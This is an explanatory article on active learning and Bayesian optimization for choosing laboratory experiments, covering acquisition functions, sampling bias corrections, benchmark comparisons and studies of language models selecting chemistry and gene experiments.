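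### How the loop works

1. The laboratory starts with some results, from old notebooks or from a random design.
2. Software fits a model that gives two numbers for every untested condition, a predicted outcome and an uncertainty. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts from similar conditions that the laboratory has tested and becomes less certain the further it gets from them.
3. An acquisition function, the formula that scores candidate experiments, combines the two numbers.
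4. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.
5. The software adds the result to the data and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or the outcome is good enough.

The right acquisition function depends on the goal. A chemist who wants to map where a reaction works should test the conditions whose results would improve the model most, but one who only wants the highest yield has no reason to map a region where everything fails. Active learning aimed at finding the best result is called Bayesian optimization. The two goals can conflict. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports a test on 36 sets of protein measurements, with three runs of each method and a language model steering the search. Random picks produced a model that ranked protein variants better than the model produced by a standard optimization formula's picks (0.647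 against 0.576 on a transformed correlation), but they scored worse on recovering good variants (0.358 against 0.406).

That formula is the upper confidence bound:

score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted outcome for condition x, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose a laboratory's best yield so far is 70%, at pH 8, and the software has to choose between another reaction near pH 8 and one at pH 4:

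| | Near pH 8 | pH 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 70% | 50% |
| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | 3 points | 15 points |
| Score with κ = 1 | 73 | 65 |
| Score with κ = 2 | 76 | 80 |

The software stays with the familiar condition when κ is 1 and tries pH 4 when κ is 2, with the switch at about 1.7. If the reaction at pH 4 then yields 45%, the uncertainty there might shrink to 3 points. The score would fall to 51, and the software would go back to pH 8 having lost one experiment.

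MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, also used two other standard functions. Probability of improvement is the chance of beating the best result so far. Expected improvement also takes into account the size of the gain:

expected improvement = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here b is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of a standard normal distribution. In the example, the probability of improvement is 50% near pH 8 and the expected improvement is 1.2 points, compared with 9% and 0.6 points at pH 4. Both functions are higher near pH 8, so using either one would lead to that choice. Whoever picks the formula and its settings therefore also decides how readily the laboratory will leave its usual conditions.

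### Where chemists' habits survive

Before the loop begins, people also choose what information the model can use to compare one chemical with another. MacKnight and colleagues tried Bayesian optimization with and without calculated molecular properties. Including these properties helped on one set of amide couplings, hurt on one set of Suzuki couplings and one set of Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, and made little difference elsewhere. In biology, *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process that estimated how similar genes are from a database of protein interactions. If biologists have recorded few interactions for a gene, such a model will learn little about it from results on other genes.

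People also write the list of options that active learning chooses from. The Buchwald–Hartwig dataset, for example, contains only three bases and four ligands, and the A-Lab's active learning could use only ingredients that are stable in air.

People also choose the objective. In a set of Chan–Lam couplings, chemists wanted a product with one added group rather than two. MacKnight and colleagues' software prioritized the yield of the desired product and factored in the unwanted product only for candidates in roughly the top 30% for desired yield. A different threshold could have led the search to different candidates.

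The starting data may be the hardest of these influences to notice. In Jia and colleagues' notebooks, nearly every reaction was at pH 8, so pH looked unimportant. Such data contain almost no evidence about how quickly results change with pH. If the default setting of a Gaussian process fitted to them assumes slow change, the model will report nearly as little uncertainty for its predictions at pH 4 as for those at pH 8.

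### How an overconfident model can ignore a region for good

Suppose the model in the example estimates the uncertainty at pH 4 as 5 points instead of 15. With κ at 2, pH 4 now scores 60, below pH 8's 76. The laboratory runs more reactions near pH 8, which reduces the uncertainty there, but even with no uncertainty, pH 8 would still score 70. The software therefore never tries pH 4, and no result corrects its prediction, even if the true yield there is 90%.

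A κ above 4 would eventually make the software test pH 4. Some versions of the method raise κ slowly as the experiments go on, though perhaps too slowly for a laboratory that can run only 50 reactions. Choosing some experiments at random is simpler and works even if the model's uncertainty estimates are badly wrong.

Language-model agents can make a similar mistake without any formula. Werbrouck and colleagues, whose agents got stuck in the simulated reactor, also had agents work out which items an imaginary alien market refuses to sell. The rule was that no item's name could contain a "p" or an "m". Agents very often tried "apple" first, and some then proposed and seemingly confirmed that the market rejects words with a double "p". The market does reject all such words, so testing more of them could never expose the error, but a single test of a word with one "p" would have. Most of the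 models also stopped experimenting too early, and they did much better when the researchers required a set number of experiments.

### Correcting for the algorithm's own choices

Even when active learning works well, its data are a biased sample. A search for high yields runs most of its experiments under conditions that give high yields, so its average result overstates the yield of a typical condition. Publishing every result removes reporting bias, but choice bias remains, now from the algorithm rather than the chemists. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) cites earlier work observing that datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them. An AI research agent could then learn from the data without any information about how the experiments were chosen.

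The simple weighting for random samples does not work here, because the chance of picking each condition changes after every result and the software never picks the same one twice. Farquhar and colleagues derived a weight for the result of the mth experiment:

weight = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the number of conditions, M is the number the laboratory tests in total, and q is the probability that the algorithm would pick that condition at that step. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 of 1,000 conditions. The result of the first pick gets a weight of 0.32 if that pick was four times as likely as under an even draw, and 3.7 if it was a quarter as likely. If every draw is even, or the laboratory tests every condition, all the weights are 1.

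As with random samples, the correction is complete only if every untested condition has some chance of selection. The usual rule of running the highest-scoring experiment gives all the others no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or picking at random some of the time. If the algorithm can never choose from a fifth of the conditions, and the model's average error on those is 0.5, the weighted estimate of its overall error will be 0.1 too low. An overconfident model would therefore look most accurate when the excluded conditions were the ones where its error was highest.

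Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the weights improved a straight-line fit but made neural networks that classify images slightly worse in most tests. The algorithm had picked unusually hard cases, which make a model's error look too high. Neural networks also tend to memorise their training data, which makes the error look too low. The two distortions had partly cancelled out, and the weights removed only the first. Farquhar and colleagues see little risk in using the weights to evaluate a finished model. A laboratory could do that with its existing active-learning data if it had saved the selection probabilities.

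### Comparisons with random choice and with chemists

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies containing 63 benchmarks. Its main measure, the acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number active learning needs. The 33 factors in its table range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

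The conclusion that self-driving laboratories are six times faster than random sampling rests on a median that mixes several kinds of comparison. Some entries compare active learning with a grid, with people or with another algorithm. For the 19 that compare it with random search, the median speedup is 5. Only two of those 19 come from new laboratory experiments, and the rest replay old data or use simulations. The highest speedup, a factor of 100, comes from a simulated search for metal films that used a model built from real experiments.

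These figures probably overstate the benefits of active learning. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, but only 40% reported any benchmark, and researchers who build an algorithm have little reason to publish a test in which another method did better. The review therefore relies on a selective record, which is the problem active learning is meant to remedy.

The benefit also depends on how the laboratory measures it. In a search for tough 3D-printed structures, Bayesian optimization needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search, but with the same number of experiments, its best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the grid's. This toughness ratio cannot exceed the best possible outcome divided by the typical one, so it stays small when most designs are decent. Across studies, the advantage over random sampling peaked at 10 to 20 experiments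 per variable and then declined, because random sampling eventually finds good conditions too. A materials search in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) is a more typical success. After 100 experiments, two strategies that used information about crystal phases were expected to reach 1.8 and 2 times the best value from random sampling.

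In the largest comparison with experts that Adesiji and colleagues describe, Shields and colleagues tested Bayesian optimization against 50 chemists, using existing data for a reaction that joins two ring molecules. The chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the average of 50 runs of the algorithm had overtaken the chemists' average. The algorithm found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. So the chemists' experience gave them a better start, but they made less use of the results. In a simpler problem where only temperature varied, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten.

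The choice of model can matter more than the decision to use active learning. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, compared two active-learning methods with random choice on three sets of molecules. The table gives the average number of top-10% molecules that each method found in five runs:

| Property | Molecules tested | Random choice | Gaussian process | Linear model with upper confidence bound |
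|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionization energy | 640 of 11,565 | 78 | 151 | 283 |
| Solubility in water | 320 of 1,128 | 29 | 35 | 76 |
| Hydration energy | 160 of 642 | 14 | 17 | 39 |

The Gaussian process barely beat random choice on the two smaller sets. In gene experiments that tested 640 of more than 18,000 genes, it found 5% to 42% fewer hits than random choice in four of five datasets, and nearly six times as many in the fifth. The linear model beat random choice in all eight datasets. A laboratory cannot know in advance which model will suit its problem, which is another reason to run some random experiments for comparison.

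Active learning also helps little when good conditions are common. In one of MacKnight and colleagues' datasets, which covers 960 Suzuki couplings, the median random search reached close to 100% conversion within 20 experiments, so no method could do noticeably better.

### Language models that choose experiments

A language model can replace both the statistical model and the acquisition function. Given the list of options and the results so far, it selects the next experiment. Because it was trained on the published record, it might reintroduce chemists' habits into the choice of experiments.

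By contrast, MacKnight and colleagues found that the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five of six datasets of published reactions, all five with a single objective. They tested 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimization, giving each method 20 runs of 20 experiments. On the Buchwald–Hartwig couplings and a set of reductive aminations, a run by a model from Anthropic or OpenAI would beat a run by Bayesian optimization at least three times out of four, counting ties as half. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth dataset, the Chan–Lam reactions, which have two objectives and are less familiar chemistry.

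On most of the datasets, most of the language models also spread their choices more widely than Bayesian optimization did. MacKnight and colleagues measured this spread by calculating the entropy of each run's choices for each variable, scaled so that 1 means equal use of every option, and averaging the results. Relying on prior knowledge therefore did not make the models repeat a few popular reagents.

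These results have some limits. All six datasets let the method choose the starting materials as well as the conditions, whereas a chemist usually has a particular product in mind. Textbook knowledge of which starting materials react easily would help a language model reach a high yield without finding better conditions for a difficult reaction. The datasets also existed before the tests, so the models could have been trained on them. MacKnight and colleagues argue that the models did well on amide couplings too recent to be in their training data, but the preprint behind that dataset appears to date from 2024, so some of the newer models could have been trained on it. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous variables such as temperature, but none of their datasets includes such variables. Cang's finding that language models tend to choose whole numbers somewhat supports that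 advice.

Gupta and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion by testing whether a language model learns from experimental results. After each round, they shuffled the outcomes among the experiments before reporting them to the model. A model that learns from results should then find fewer hits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 hits across five gene datasets with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones, so its choices seem to have come almost entirely from what it already knew.

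Wainrib and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Owkin, repeated the test with newer models. Their task was to find which of about 8,000 gene knockouts change a given feature of a cell's appearance, in ten rounds of 100. They averaged over ten features, with ten runs of each:

| Method | Hits found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process with upper confidence bound | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
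| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results with more detail and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Sonnet 4.6 clearly benefited from the true results. The older Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from them, which could be due to chance. About 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not in the library, and the software filled those places at random. Part of Sonnet 4.6's gain may come from its instructions, where the software listed the most common name prefixes among the hits. Related genes often share a prefix, so this list was a hint. Shuffling the results would scramble the hint too, so the test cannot separate its effect from that of the model's own reasoning.

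*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) found a similar mixture in a machine-learning task, where a language model started with useful prior knowledge and then adjusted to the results. Language models can also help with mapping. In *LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets*, a language model chose gene experiments to train a predictive model. Its choices gave the best predictions for all five pathways tested in one cell line, but for only two of four in another.

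### When language models stay near familiar answers

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, measured both success and breadth on 20 genetic screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes in each. The last column estimates how many distinct groups of biological pathways a method covered within one screen:

| Method | Hits relative to chance | Pathway groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.04 | 56.9 |
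| BioBO (Bayesian optimization) | 2.59 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no results | 4.38 | 34.3 |
| AssayFormer, trained on 1,349 earlier screens | 4.83 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 46.6 |

Here the language models searched more narrowly than Bayesian optimization, the opposite of what MacKnight and colleagues found, yet they identified nearly twice as many hits. The screens date from after 2021, so the language models may have read about some of the results, but a narrow search can also do well because it targets the right area. The drawback of searching narrowly appeared later, when Gemini levelled off after doing well in the early rounds, while AssayFormer kept improving as results came in. Gemini also kept about 91% of its advantage over chance when it was given no results, so it was mostly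 relying on its prior assumptions about each screen.

The two studies' results probably differ because of how the options were presented. MacKnight and colleagues gave the models a short menu, with between two and 72 options for each variable, so an unpopular reagent was as easy to pick as a popular one. In the genetic screens, the models had to name genes from a pool of many thousands, and they are more likely to name well-known ones. The goals also differed. A chemist looking for one good set of conditions gains nothing from testing near-duplicates, whereas a biologist counting hits benefits from testing every gene related to the last hit. Wainrib and colleagues saw Sonnet 4.6 do this, testing the remaining members of a protein complex after one proved to be a hit.

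The measures of breadth are not equivalent either. High entropy over a menu means that a model used many of the options people had listed, all of which could be conventional. It does not show that the model would have suggested anything missing from the menu. Giving a language model the genes in short random batches, with a description of each, would test whether the menu accounts for the difference.

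The best choice of method also depends on how familiar the reaction is. On the less-studied Chan–Lam reactions, several language models improved when MacKnight and colleagues gave them the paper that reported the data, although that paper may also have revealed some of the answers. For an unfamiliar reaction, a statistical model with some random experiments is the safer choice. For a familiar one, the results from Edwards and colleagues support letting a language model pick the first few rounds and then switching to a method that responds more to the data. In their screens, this combination found more hits than either method alone and covered about a third more pathway groups than Gemini alone.
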